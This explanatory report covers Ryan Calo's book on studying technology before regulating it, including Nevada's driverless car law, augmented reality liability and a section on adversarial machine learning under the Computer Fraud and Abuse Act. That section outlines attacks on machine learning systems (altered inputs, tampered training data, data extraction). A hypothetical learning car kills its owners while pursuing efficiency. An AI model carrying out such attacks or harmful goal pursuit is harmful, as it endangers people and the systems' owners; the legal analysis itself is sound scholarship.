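# Ryan Calo's "Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach"

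## What is the book, and why does Calo think law needs a method for technology?

*Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* is Ryan Calo's 160-page book about how lawyers should study a technology before they recommend rules for it. Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposes four steps: define the technology, envision its effects on people, analyse those effects against a stated standard, and choose a legal intervention. Oxford University Press released the e-book on 7 November 2025. Booksellers give publication dates of 26 November 2025 for the American hardcover and 17 February 2026 for the European hardback.

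Calo writes mostly about privacy, robotics and artificial intelligence, and does much of his work with non-lawyers. R Street Institute's *Ryan Calo*, a short biography, lists him as a founder of the university's Tech Policy Lab with Batya Friedman, an information scientist, and Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer scientist. The lab combines their fields with law to study technology policy. He was a research fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society before he moved to Washington in 2012, and he has testified before the US Senate several times.

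The book has four chapters and a conclusion. "Technology as Social Fact" sets out what Calo thinks lawyers get wrong about technology. "The Scale and the Reactor" compares legal scholarship with science and technology studies (STS), which studies how society and technology shape each other. "Though This Be Madness" presents the method, and "Application" applies it to augmented reality, machine learning and cochlear implants.

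Calo told UW News, the university's news service, that he wrote the book primarily for junior scholars and students who are new to the field. He also had congressional staff in mind. When a senator mentions that constituents are worried about augmented reality or deepfakes, a staffer with no procedure to follow calls some experts, reads newspaper articles and talks to industry. Calo wants to give such staffers a starting point.

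The idea for the book goes back nearly a decade. In *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, an interview with the editor of Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2025), Calo recalls that a junior member of a mailing list for internet law professors asked for a book that showed how work in the field is done. Nobody answered for a day or two, and then someone suggested Laurence Tribe's *Channeling Technology Through Law*. Calo dated Tribe's book to the 1960s in that interview, but to 1973 in a conversation with the legal scholar Danielle Citron on Future Knowledge's podcast *Law and Technology*. The library record for *Channeling technology through law* (1973) confirms the later date. Tribe's subject was the Office of Technology Assessment, a body of experts that advised Congress until Congress defunded it in 1995.

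Many people wrote about law and the internet in the meantime, and Calo names Lawrence Lessig's *Code* as one example. He objects that such books are not mainly about law's role in relation to technology, and that scholars have never written down their methods. In a passage that Wu (2026) quotes in *Book review*, he writes that the field "often lacks the rigor, coherence, and consistency that analysis of technology demands." He is also concerned about the field's identity. Technology now touches nearly every area of law, so the subject matter no longer distinguishes specialists from their colleagues, but Calo thinks a shared method could.

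An early workshop version of the book had the same aims. Calo planned to persuade readers that law and technology is a coherent field, to state a method for it, and to try the method on past, present and anticipated technologies. He called this the "ends-affordance approach", a name he later dropped, though he kept the concept of affordances.

### Affordances and the definition of technology

Calo defines technology as "physical or digital artifacts and systems intended to alter human affordances". An affordance, a term from perceptual psychology, is something that an object or environment makes it possible for a person to do. It depends on the person as well as the object or environment. For example, an adult can open a door with a handle at adult chest height, but a toddler can't reach it.

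Calo's definition of technology is narrower than many in the literature. Early philosophers of technology such as Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford counted techniques as well as machines, so a recipe would qualify, as would Taylorism, the practice of breaking factory work into timed motions. Calo excludes techniques. He also excludes race, which the sociologist Ruha Benjamin treats as a technology, and law, which the legal scholar Joshua Fairfield calls "the social technology of regulating human behavioral change" in *Runaway Technology*. Calo told Hendrix that he does not claim his definition should take priority over others and only wants readers to know what he is discussing.

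Calo prefers this definition because, as he said in the conversation with Citron, the material character of technology is the source of some of the interesting legal puzzles, and a change in what people can do is what will matter legally. On this view, an account of drones should describe what the police can now observe from the air that they could not observe before, and the number of propellers hardly matters. The definition has odd results in borderline cases, though. It does not cover a foreman who times workers with a clipboard, because he is applying a technique, but it does cover an app that enforces the same timings.

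### Why the book opens with the Amish

Calo begins both the book and his undergraduate course with the Amish, Christian communities in North America known for refusing much modern machinery. His students read a paper by James Wetmore on how the Amish decide which technologies to use. The Amish ask whether a technology is consistent with their values of community and service, and sometimes choose an older or less efficient version because it fits those values better. For example, Amish people who sell furniture and vegetables need to telephone their customers, but they typically put the phone in a shared place, like a payphone, because they think a phone in the home would draw people away from each other.

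Calo also cites Orthodox Jews, who debate which devices they may use on the Sabbath, and a group of young "Neo-Luddites" in New York who gave up smartphones for flip phones. He uses these examples to challenge what he regards as an American reflex to treat each new product as inevitable and law as a way to clean up afterwards. He is not recommending a return to the horse and buggy.

The Amish example shows that a community can choose its technologies, but not how a large and divided one would do it. The Amish are a small group with shared values and strong means of holding members to them, and a country of several hundred million people has neither. Individuals can't always decline a technology either. When the host of the Citron event raised the argument that people who dislike a technology don't have to use it, Calo pointed to a city that installs cameras with facial recognition, which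 nobody walking down the street can opt out of.

### Technology looks inevitable

Chapter one starts from the claim that technology is a social fact. Calo uses the phrase loosely, to mean that technology, like religion or race, both shapes society and is shaped by it. He thinks technology differs from religion and race mainly in how people perceive it. He calls people's misperceptions of technology "technological fog", a phrase Daniel Gervais highlights in his Jotwell review, and says they come in three kinds.

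One is the belief that technology is inevitable. Calo thinks it is contingent, meaning it could have been otherwise. The crude form of the belief is that progress just happens. A subtler form does more damage in legislatures, where lawmakers assume that the version of a technology a company presents to them is the only one possible.

Calo's favourite case is Nevada's driverless car law. As he tells it, Google's lobbyists offered Nevada the chance to be the first state to allow driverless cars and told legislators how to define them. The definition covered any computer that does what a human driver would ordinarily do. This suited Google, whose car did everything by computer. But luxury carmakers noticed that lane correction, adaptive cruise control and self-parking seemed to fall under the law too, which would have meant special licence plates and a $10 million bond. Within a year, Calo says,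 Nevada had to repeal the law and start over.

The public record supports the outline of Calo's account but corrects several details. Nevada's legislature passed Assembly Bill 511 in June 2011, and Los Angeles Times' *Nevada authorizes driverless cars (like the ones at Google)* (2011) reported it as the first legislation of its kind in the country. The law depended on two definitions. Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.020* (2011) defined artificial intelligence as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings", which is as broad as Calo remembers. But a driverless car also had to use that intelligence, with sensors and satellite positioning, to drive itself without a human's active intervention. A car that merely keeps its lane arguably does not do that. Carmakers did have an ambiguity to worry about, and it was publicly known. Stanford CIS (2011), a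 post from the centre where Calo had his fellowship, welcomed the bill in April, before it had cleared committee, but raised reservations about its definition of an autonomous vehicle.

Fixing the statute took two years and two steps. First, the state department in charge adopted a regulation, Nevada Legislature's *R084 11A*, committing it to read the statute as excluding parking assistance, adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and similar systems, unless the car could also do all the mechanical work of driving. Calo may mean this quicker fix when he speaks of a year. The legislature then added much the same list of exclusions to the statute through Senate Bill 313, which became law on 2 June 2013, according to LegiScan's *NV SB313* (2013). The list appears in Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.025* (2014). At the hearing that March, the Nevada Senate Committee on Transportation (2013)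 heard first from a representative of the carmakers' alliance, which fits Calo's account of who was complaining.

Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.060* (2014) sets the bond for testing at $5 million, half what Calo recalls, and the legislature added that section only in 2013. The legislature also did not repeal the whole law. The driverless car chapter dates from 2011 and was amended in 2013 and 2017, though its list of terms no longer includes the old definition of artificial intelligence. Calo's point still holds, because the legislature wrote a definition with one company's car in mind and had to write another once it considered other companies' cars.

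He saw the same thing when he testified at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on drones. A small quadcopter with two cameras and a flight time of about 15 minutes sat in front of the senators throughout the session. Calo thinks the senators and their constituents were really worried about new powers of aerial surveillance, but the harmless-looking quadcopter became everyone's point of reference. The bills that followed used the Federal Aviation Administration's definition of a drone, so they missed other ways of watching people from the air, and Calo says they were poorly suited to later machines. He has since seen a police drone that has radar and night vision and can fly for an hour. He says some state laws on sidewalk delivery robots similarly described a 90-pound robot with six wheels, because that was what the leading company made.

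### Technology hides the people responsible

When someone acts through a device, its designers' choices affect what happens, even though the designers are usually not there. Wu quotes the book's statement that "technology means someone else not present is participating". Calo compares the effect to a shell game, the street swindle in which a ball moves under three cups and the player always picks the wrong one.

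Calo's main example is a death in Arizona. A driverless car that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman as she crossed the road at night, away from the crosswalk. The person Uber had hired to sit behind the wheel and watch the road had looked away. The car, a Volvo, came with a collision-avoidance system, which Uber had switched off so that it could test its own. The monitor looked away for a moment after hours in a car that drove itself, while Uber had as long as it liked to decide whether to switch off the Volvo system. Prosecutors charged the monitor with criminally negligent homicide. Federal investigators found fault with Uber's safety culture, but the company settled with the victim's family and was not charged.

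One prosecution is weak evidence about the law in general. In ICDS's *Playing the shell game with technology* (2025), an interview for an Estonian defence institute, Calo supports the example with a paper by the legal scholar David Vladeck. He says it shows that courts in case after case of automation look for a human to blame and generally don't settle on the designer. If responsibility is spread too thinly to see, one answer, as Wu notes, is to concentrate it by law. Strict liability does this by making a party pay for harm however careful that party was.

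Calo also describes a case in which there may be no hidden culprit. A hybrid car designed to learn to save energy learns that it runs more efficiently when it starts the day with a full battery. One night the owner parks it in the garage without plugging it in. The car runs its petrol engine to charge itself, and carbon monoxide kills the household. The engineers can credibly tell a jury that they neither intended this nor could have imagined it. Criminal law then has no guilty mind to punish, and American courts are reluctant to find fault where nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A legislature could still decide who pays. But investigating the designers more thoroughly would not settle who is to blame, so Calo's diagnosis of hidden decisions does not resolve this case.

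### Technology seems impossible or unwise to regulate

Wu distinguishes two forms of this belief in the book. The complexity problem is the claim that new technology is too complicated for lawmakers. The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than law can respond. Calo and Hendrix discussed a further obstacle, "innovation fetishism", a phrase Calo came across elsewhere. It means valuing innovation so far above the other things a society cares about that regulation looks imprudent even where it is feasible.

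He illustrates it with contact-tracing apps, which were meant to use phones' Bluetooth signals to warn people who had been near someone infected with Covid-19. Calo wrote an article for Brookings with the security technologist Ashkan Soltani and an epidemiologist, arguing that the apps could not do what their makers hoped. He now calls them an utter failure, but his support for that verdict in the interview is weaker than the verdict itself, since he relies on his own prediction and cites no estimate of infections prevented. He also says he has never heard anyone involved admit the failure. He recalls an official post-mortem that blamed people's privacy fears and their reluctance to use the apps, as a faith healer blames the patient for not believing. If the public forgets each disappointment, the next product gets the same deference as the last. Calo does, however, credit mRNA vaccines with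 getting the world through the pandemic.

Calo concedes some truth in the familiar remark that technology is fast and law is slow, but he considers it dramatically overstated. Other things move quickly too, and law has coped. Americans amended their Constitution to ban alcohol in 1919 and amended it again to allow it in 1933, fourteen years later rather than the ten Calo gives. They rewrote labour laws to bring women into wartime jobs and rewrote them again when the soldiers came home. Countries agreed a treaty on outer space within a decade of the first satellite.

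These examples show that governments can act fast when they want to. They are less useful for answering the worry that a fast law will be a bad one, and Nevada partly supports that worry, since its legislature moved early and got the definition wrong. Calo's better reply is that some laws are broad standards that do not depend on a description of any product. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has a mandate to police unfair and deceptive practices, so it could pursue "dark patterns", website designs that trick users, without waiting for a statute about them. However, such standards leave companies less sure in advance of what is allowed.

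Calo also thinks Americans remember only half of an older argument. In *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described a double bind. Early on, regulators don't have enough information to know how a technology will turn out. Later they know, but they lack the power to change it because companies have grown rich on it and people have come to depend on it. Calo thinks the pacing problem corresponds only to the first bind, and that anyone who hears only that half will conclude that it is safest to wait. The second bind means that waiting is risky too. Lavrenteva (2025), in *Book Review*, sums up his position by saying that he recasts the pacing problem as an analytical difficulty and denies that it justifies paralysis.

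Wu accepts that the complexity and pacing problems are real but points out that not every jurisdiction has treated them as reasons to leave technology unregulated. The European Union has passed one framework after another, as Calo acknowledges, though it has had different difficulties. Definitions in the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, conflict with those in the General Data Protection Regulation, and the drafters of the Artificial Intelligence Act had trouble fitting in general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

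Europe's regulation of technology helps Calo's case in one way, because it is good evidence that technology is governable. But it also makes his diagnosis more specific to the United States. If the same technologies reached both places and only the United States held back from regulating them, American politics explains the inaction better than the technology does, and a method for legal analysis cannot create political will. Calo partly concedes this when he tells Citron's audience that regulation is often a matter of will, not feasibility. Europe's difficulties offer more promising support for his method, because they are largely problems of definition, like Nevada's, and arise for governments that have already decided to act.

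## How do the four steps work?

Before setting out his method, Calo spends chapter two on science and technology studies (STS), whose scholars reached many of his conclusions first. *The Scale and the Reactor* (Calo, 2022) is the article that became this chapter. In it, Calo argued that American law professors were only beginning to draw on STS, and he wanted them to do so more without giving up what is distinctive about legal scholarship.

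In a 2023 review of the article for Jotwell, the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog quotes Calo's complaint that lawyers have been sounding similar notes to STS "without listening to its music". Wu gives an example from the book. Legal scholars of the internet prize "generative" technologies, which let users build things the makers never planned. STS writers had made a similar point decades earlier, under the name "conviviality".

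Calo thinks lawyers who skip STS duplicate effort and repeat errors that STS scholars learned to avoid, above all technological determinism, the belief that a technology follows its own course and pushes everyone's behaviour in one direction. He takes the opposite view from STS, that technology is contingent and that social and cultural forces shape it. He also thinks more contact with STS would have given lawyers better metaphors and more case studies.

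But Calo doesn't want lawyers to turn into STS scholars. "Law, unlike STS, must decide who owes what to whom," he writes, in a passage Gervais quotes in his Jotwell review. A judge hearing an injured person's claim has to decide it, however complicated the situation is. Calo thinks the vast majority of STS work is theoretical, and that STS scholars rarely say what ought to be done or offer a practical remedy. Lawyers who did the same would risk a "constant state of watchful paralysis".

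Calo also suggests that STS scholars could learn from lawyers on this point. Wu disagrees, arguing that a study that only describes how something works still adds to human understanding and may inspire later work that does recommend something. Wu adds that if STS scholars could rely on lawyers to read their work, they would have little reason to add policy proposals of their own. This seems right, but it doesn't undermine the method, which is for people who do mean to make a recommendation. Calo doesn't dismiss description either, since his earlier article *Commuting to Mars* (2019) listed purely descriptive research among the options open to scholars of law and technology.

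Calo sets out the steps in chapter three. He told Hendrix that they closely resemble what most scholars in the field already do, except that he has made the order explicit and added tools from other disciplines. He also said that they are "not a roadmap for writing an article", so the finished article doesn't need four parts. A scholar or a Senate staffer works through them before writing, to identify their assumptions and check that they are studying the right thing. Calo also wants authors to tell readers what standard they are using. In her review, Lavrenteva emphasises that authors should explain at each stage why they chose their technology, area of law and point of view.

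### Define

The author first defines the subject. According to Wu, this means deciding how general it should be, which features are essential to the technology, and which distinguish it from others.

The first of these decisions matters because the name of a technology can cover very different things. "Augmented reality", for instance, covers both Pokémon Go and the displays in fighter jets. "AI" is even broader. Calo told Future Knowledge that AI is a set of techniques for approximating some aspect of human cognition, not a single thing like a train. A legislature that sets out to regulate "AI" therefore still has to choose what to regulate. When Calo discusses AI agents, he starts with what he thinks sets them apart from earlier software: they work towards a goal through several steps of reasoning and may then act on the world, for example by making a stock trade. He counts the Roomba,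 a robot vacuum cleaner, as an early example, which shows how hard it is to say what is new, since Roombas were in use long before AI agents became a concern.

Separating essential features from contingent ones makes the author think about other forms the technology could take. Nevada's legislators skipped this when they based their law on Google's car.

At this step, Wu would also have authors consult the definitions that other fields use, so that lawyers and engineers can talk to each other and adopt each other's remedies. This is sensible advice, but the drone bills in Congress show a danger in it. The bills use a definition from an aviation regulator, whose purposes differ from those of a legislator worried about privacy.

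### Envision

Next, Calo asks how the technology affects people's lives, including whom it affects, who benefits, who bears the burdens, and when the changes will arrive. He considers this the hardest step and borrows most from other disciplines here.

The concept of affordances supplies the basic question of what people can now do that they couldn't do before. Value sensitive design helps identify who is affected. Batya Friedman, Calo's co-founder at the Tech Policy Lab, pioneered this approach, in which designers identify the people a technology affects and build their values into it. Its practitioners distinguish direct stakeholders, who use the technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. If a city installs cameras with facial recognition, the police officer at the screen is a direct stakeholder and a passer-by is an indirect one. Scenario planning deals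 with uncertainty about the future. Planners write several different but plausible futures and ask how a proposal would fare in each, rather than relying on a single forecast.

Calo brings in these tools because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a technology when it is new and find it hard to change by the time they understand it. Hartzog has heard colleagues call this the "avocado ripeness" problem, because it always seems either too early or too late to act. The tools are meant to ease the early half of the dilemma by helping lawmakers work out a technology's likely effects while it is still easy to change.

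How much the tools can ease it is uncertain. Calo told Hendrix that many of the things his colleagues warned about are now happening, along with "a bunch of things that none of us even anticipated". More modestly, scenario planning can show an author that a proposed law would work well only in one particular future, and the author can then look for a law that would work well in several.

Wu points out that there are other ways to envision a technology's effects, and thinks authors should use their normative baseline to justify their choice. But the baseline doesn't come until the next step. Someone who cares most about inequality will want to know from the start who gains and who loses, and may not find out by asking what a typical user can now do. Authors will therefore have to choose a baseline early or return to this step later. Calo has no obvious reason to object to either, since he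 means the steps as preparation.

### Analyse

At the third step, the author makes two choices. The first is whether to study how the technology relates to law in general or the legal questions that a particular version of it raises. The second is the normative baseline, the standard for judging the technology's effects. Calo says he doesn't often see authors state this baseline, though he told Hendrix that lawyers love to tell people what they ought to do.

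Wu reports three baselines from the book. One is the state of affairs that the technology disrupted, which an author can try to restore. Calo's example is privacy law, which often protects sensitive information, such as health data, more strictly than other information. Machine learning can infer sensitive information from innocuous information, so people lose protection even though no legislature decided to remove it. Restoring that protection means extending the law to inferred data, as Calo says Washington State has done. He thinks much of the scholarship since Lessig takes this approach. In *Commuting to Mars* he called such work both progressive and conservative, because its authors accept technological progress as inevitable and then want the law changed to put things back as they were.

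An author can instead pursue a goal that predates the technology, such as efficiency or racial justice. Calo also mentions the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who judge a society by what its members are actually able to do and be.

The remaining option is to argue for a new state of affairs that the technology has made possible. Calo takes this approach to AI agents. He says companies and governments have for generations burdened individuals with unpaid "shadow work", such as filling in forms and waiting on the phone. If agents could take over that work, going back to life before agents would be a loss. Calo would then lean towards holding developers liable only for negligence (failing to take reasonable care), provided the field had workable precautions by which to judge what is reasonable. If agents only put people out of work and concentrate wealth at the top,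 he sees much less reason to be lenient.

A reader could accept all of Calo's facts and still reject his conclusion if they wanted to restore the job market as it was before AI agents. Stating a baseline shows readers where they disagree with the author, though it doesn't show that the baseline is the right one. Wu notes that Calo has his own normative goal here, which is to make debates about law and technology more transparent.

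### Intervene

Finally, the author maps the possible legal responses, chooses one and defends it. This includes deciding whether the government should regulate at all and, if so, how and why in that way. Calo thinks lawyers have something particular to offer here because they understand relatively well who holds power and the obstacles to using it.

Calo told Future Knowledge that mapping the options shows there are alternatives to banning a technology everywhere or letting companies do as they like. A single state or city can test a rule. Legislators can write a broad standard instead of a detailed rule, or change the conditions under which injured people can recover damages.

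Wu objects that Calo frames the choice as government action or none, which leaves out rules that other people make. Some of the earliest structured attempts to regulate AI-generated content online came from volunteer moderators on Reddit, who set rules for their own communities. Wu thinks such communities are often the first to adopt or resist a new technology, and that authors who ignore them may propose something redundant. The objection is a good one, and Calo's opening example supports it, since the Amish put the telephone in a shared place without a legislature's help. A moderator's rule applies only within its forum, so it can't replace a statute, but the analysis should still include it.

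### A worked example: paying for driverless car accidents

In 2019 Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two leading scholars of civil liability, proposed a new way to compensate people injured by driverless cars. Calo wrote *Commuting to Mars* in reply, six years before the book came out. He mentioned in the article that he was developing his views for a larger project on law and technology. He did not organise the article by the four steps, so the arrangement below is this report's reconstruction.

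As Calo describes it, the proposal would take effect once driverless cars reached a critical mass, say a quarter of all registered vehicles. Congress would then pass a law that overrode state statutes and court-made rules. Manufacturers would pay for bodily injuries through a mandatory fund, which would replace injured people's right to claim under the ordinary rules. Abraham and Rabin argued that neither federal agencies nor juries have the expertise to compare the algorithms in different cars. Calo supports them with an example. When Congress asked the Department of Transportation whether faulty software was making Toyotas accelerate suddenly, the department had to ask NASA, which took four months to clear the software.

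**Define.** Better sensors and machine learning make driverless cars possible, but Calo argues that putting them in a traditional car was not inevitable. In the 1990s the Department of Transportation expected most of the intelligence to be in the road, with cars following virtual rails, and it funded a much-praised demonstration in California in 1997. If that design had been adopted, a liability scheme built around each manufacturer's algorithms would have been of little use. Calo did not expect the basic design to change again soon, so he accepted Abraham and Rabin's assumption about the technology. He was less satisfied with their scope. Drones, delivery carts and surgical robots also run on algorithms that juries can't evaluate, so he questioned setting up an expensive scheme for cars alone. A defender could answer that cars injure far more people than those machines do, and that legislators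 have to start somewhere.

**Envision.** Engineers commonly rank automation on a five-level scale, which makes a driverless car look like the last small step. Calo thinks a driverless car gives people abilities of a different kind. If it can take a child to school by itself, parents may commute differently and school districts may change shape. If nobody needs to park downtown, cities may look different too. He expected fleets of cars, owned by manufacturers or cities, to replace much private ownership. Abraham and Rabin conceded in passing that private ownership might disappear, but they left property damage out of their scheme because they assumed that owners would keep buying ordinary car insurance. Calo's title refers to 1950s science fiction whose writers imagined new machines but kept the old society, with businessmen commuting to Mars on ships staffed by stewardesses in short skirts.

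By late 2026, Calo looks right about driverless cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, offers driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It has about 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Tesla sells self-driving software to private owners, but the driver must still watch the road (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). Calo also wrote that he would be surprised if Americans kept anything like their present relationship to cars, but so far most of them have. Waymo's cars are a tiny fraction of the well over 200 million vehicles registered in the country.

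Calo was less accurate about who would be responsible for driverless cars. He thought the distinctions between manufacturer, owner and consumer were likely to collapse, but companies have split the work further. Waymo buys vans from the carmaker Zeekr and fits them with its own computers and sensors. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports that Waymo offers its rides in Austin and Atlanta through Uber, which Calo had described as its nearest rival. Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, describes a plan for Europe in which one company builds the cars, another supplies the software that drives them and a third runs the taxi service. Lawmakers who wanted "the manufacturer" to pay would first have to specify which of the three they meant, which is another reason for caution, though not the one Calo had in mind.

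The analysis should also consider indirect stakeholders. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Pedestrians and other drivers share the road with these empty cars but get no ride from them.

**Analyse.** Calo could tell that Abraham and Rabin wanted readers to judge their scheme by efficiency only because he teaches the subject and recognised terms such as "adverse selection" and "transaction costs". In the book's terms, their baseline is a goal that existed before the technology. Ownership matters to that goal because a company that owns and runs its cars has different incentives from one that sells them. An author with another baseline might see driverless cars as a chance to rethink the priority that cities give to private cars,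 and an accident fund would settle very little of that question. Calo's reply also has a gap, because he never names the standard by which he prefers experiments to a national scheme.

**Intervene.** Calo objects mainly to using a national law. If it overrode the states, it would stop legislatures and courts from trying anything else before anyone knew how people would use driverless cars. He notes that workers' compensation, the apparent model for the scheme, is itself state law and varies from state to state. He still held this view in 2026, when he told UW News that states should serve as laboratories for AI laws. Nevada's experience with driverless cars supports his view, because its bad definition applied in one state and the legislature could fix it. But if states experiment, two people with the same injury from the same model of car may get different compensation in different states.

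Abraham and Rabin could reply that their scheme already allows for uncertainty, since Congress would wait until a quarter of registered vehicles drove themselves, when everyone could see who owned them. But the companies that ran the cars might by then be too powerful to regulate, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. The threshold also suits private cars better than fleets. Hubbard reports about 51,000 driverless Waymo rides a day in California in September 2026, and Herger, citing Bloomberg's estimates, puts the San Francisco and Los Angeles fleets at more than 2,100 cars combined. That is around twenty rides a day for each car, far more trips than a family car makes. Driverless fleets could therefore carry a large share of traffic, and cause a large share of accidents, long before they made up a quarter of registered vehicles.

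## Where has Calo applied the method, and what does he recommend?

Calo had already studied two of chapter four's three cases, augmented reality and machine learning, with colleagues at the Tech Policy Lab. He co-wrote those papers seven to ten years before the book, so they show his early thinking but may not match his later views.

### Augmented reality

Calo was the lead author of Tech Policy Lab's *Augmented Reality* (2015), which was the lab's first official white paper for policymakers, according to UW Information School (2016). The paper opens with Disneyland's Haunted Mansion, where visitors who ride past a long mirror see ghosts sitting beside them in the cart. Calo told Hendrix that these ghosts are augmented reality, just as phone games and pilots' displays are.

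The lab found that no simple definition fitted every case, so it listed six features that most augmented reality systems share. A system senses the user's surroundings, processes at least some of that data in real time, and adds information to what the user perceives. That information relates to what the user is experiencing at that moment. The system also tends to recognise and track real objects, and the user can usually carry or wear it. Because the list describes features rather than particular products, it still fits newer smart glasses well enough, even though Google no longer sells Glass and Microsoft no longer makes HoloLens, two of the paper's examples.

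The white paper also contains an early version of Calo's method. Computer scientists first defined the technology. Information scientists then considered how it would affect different people, with help from panels of people outside the tech mainstream. Legal researchers looked for assumptions in the law that no longer made sense. The team finished with recommendations, which the lab kept "conditional" so that policymakers with different values could use them. In the book, however, Calo commits to a particular legal response.

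His proposal depends on how augmented reality changes perception. Someone reading a book or a laptop can tell what is on the page or screen from what is in the room. Augmented reality mixes the two, so a user may see things that aren't there or miss things that are, and two people on the same street may see different versions of it. Some people with disabilities may use such a system to replace a sense, for example by turning sounds into images. A sudden loss of signal could be dangerous for them.

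Tort law, which lets injured people sue those who wronged them, developed around physical causes of harm, such as blows, collisions and defective goods. In his Jotwell review, Gervais reports that Calo thinks this focus fits augmented reality badly, because someone who alters what a person perceives can cause harm without contact. Calo wants tort law to let people sue over "contemporaneous alteration of the perceived environment."

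Suppose a man walks home in glasses that translate street signs. The glasses display a paid advertising banner over a correctly placed barrier around an open trench, and he walks into the trench and breaks his leg.

Battery, the tort of harmful contact, won't help him, because nobody touched him or meant to. Product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness, is uncertain. The lab explains that American courts generally don't count information as a product, so the publisher of a mushroom guide isn't liable to a reader who relies on it and eats a poisonous mushroom. The maker of the glasses could argue that a banner is information too. His remaining option is negligence. The lab gives the example of an advert that covers a stop sign, and suggests that the user, the manufacturer and the app developer could all be defendants. In the trench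 case, the manufacturer and the developer could blame each other, or the man for not watching where he was going.

Calo's proposal would shift attention to the overlay, which changed what the man saw while he was relying on his sight to walk. The word "contemporaneous" seems important because it distinguishes the banner from a bad map, which a walker reads and can then check against the street.

Existing law may already cover many of these harms, though. Courts routinely hear negligence claims over physical injuries such as a broken leg. Deliberately scaring someone, for example with a virtual spider on their hand, can count as assault, because making someone fear imminent harm can be enough even when no harm is possible. The proposal would probably matter most when a careless overlay frightens or misleads someone without physically injuring them, since American courts are wary of such claims.

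It would also need a limit, because altering the perceived environment is the purpose of augmented reality and the man chose to wear the glasses. Courts would have to decide which alterations he had agreed to, and whether a company alters a blind user's environment when it switches off the signals she navigates by.

### Machine learning

The book's second case concerns adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deceive machine learning systems or make them reveal data, and how to prevent this. Calo had worked on the legal side with a law student and three computer scientists. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) considered whether deceiving such a system violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which Congress passed in 1986.

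A machine learning system learns patterns from examples, such as labelled photographs, and applies them to new cases. The team described three kinds of attack. An attacker can alter the input to a finished system so that it makes a mistake, tamper with the examples it learns from, or use the system to recover private data from those examples. None of these requires the attacker to break through security. Three members of the team had shown that a person could alter a stop sign so that an image classifier would label it a speed limit sign. By 2018, most such attacks had worked only in laboratories, and the team assumed for the sake of argument that they would work elsewhere.

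The Act covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. It also covers people who knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Courts have often read it broadly, and one applied it to a man who jammed a police dispatch system with a radio signal. But another refused to apply it to a gambler who found a sequence of button presses that made a poker machine declare him the winner, because he hadn't bypassed any security.

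To see how the Act might apply to deception, Calo and his co-authors imagined the founder of a driverless car company who defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars fails to stop and someone is hurt. A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted information to the car through the sign and endangered the public. The founder could reply that he bypassed no security, and that changing what a camera sees is not the same as sending the car a command.

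A traveller might wear make-up that defeats face recognition at an airport. The authors thought most people would see this as a reasonable way to protect privacy. Yet the traveller, much like the founder, has changed how something looks so that a machine misreads it. Harm doesn't reliably separate the two cases, because a defaced sign won't always cause a crash and the Act doesn't always require harm when the computer belongs to the government. A court that convicted the founder of hacking could therefore find it hard to explain why the traveller was innocent.

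The authors concluded that the Act might or might not apply. Calo sounded surer when he and his co-author David O'Hair discussed the paper on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's podcast in about 2020. He said that the Act "technically does not reach" adversarial machine learning, but later in the conversation he called the ambiguity itself the problem.

The team expected an unclear law to cause three problems. One is that harmful conduct may go unpunished, or that prosecutors will interpret the Act broadly enough to cover it and also cover people like the traveller. The stop sign example is weak evidence that crimes will go unpunished, since states can prosecute people for vandalising road signs or endangering drivers without deciding whether anyone hacked a car. The availability of those charges better supports the view that prosecutors don't need to interpret the Act so broadly.

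Companies may also do too little to protect their products. The Federal Trade Commission pursues companies with poor security, but it has traditionally thought of security as keeping intruders out. A company could meet that standard and still sell a car that is easy to fool.

The Act also hinders research, because it has no exemption for people who test systems to improve them. Calo told the podcast about a prominent journalist who described her methods at an event and joked that she was probably violating federal law. She went ahead with her investigation, but he thought other journalists might not.

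Calo and his co-authors admitted some tension in wanting a narrow definition of hacking for prosecutors and a broad one for companies, and they proposed handling the two separately. Congress would clarify the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and exempt research into how well AI systems resist attack. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a product that is too easy to fool as unfair to consumers, without classifying the trick as hacking. They did not specify how easy to fool a product must be to count as unfair.

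In the book's terms, this is mostly an attempt to restore what a technology disrupted. Calo said on the podcast that the relevant values are usually well established, and that companies should answer for dangerous products whether the danger comes from a break-in or a sticker. He also denied that technology had moved too fast for Congress, which had had more than thirty years to update the Act. He thinks Congress hasn't done so because law enforcement likes the Act as it is.

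The courts and the Justice Department have since narrowed the Act's reach. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police sergeant who had searched a licence plate database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person does so only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The decision makes it harder to prosecute researchers who merely use a system in a way its owner dislikes. The Court didn't settle whether a written policy can put something off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier.

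*Van Buren* does less to resolve the team's own examples. A charge against the founder would rest on the Act's damage provision, which the Court did not interpret. The team also imagined an employee with access to a model that helps doctors choose drug doses, whose queries reconstruct the personal data behind it. This employee resembles the sergeant, but a prosecutor could argue that the personal data was off limits even though the model was not.

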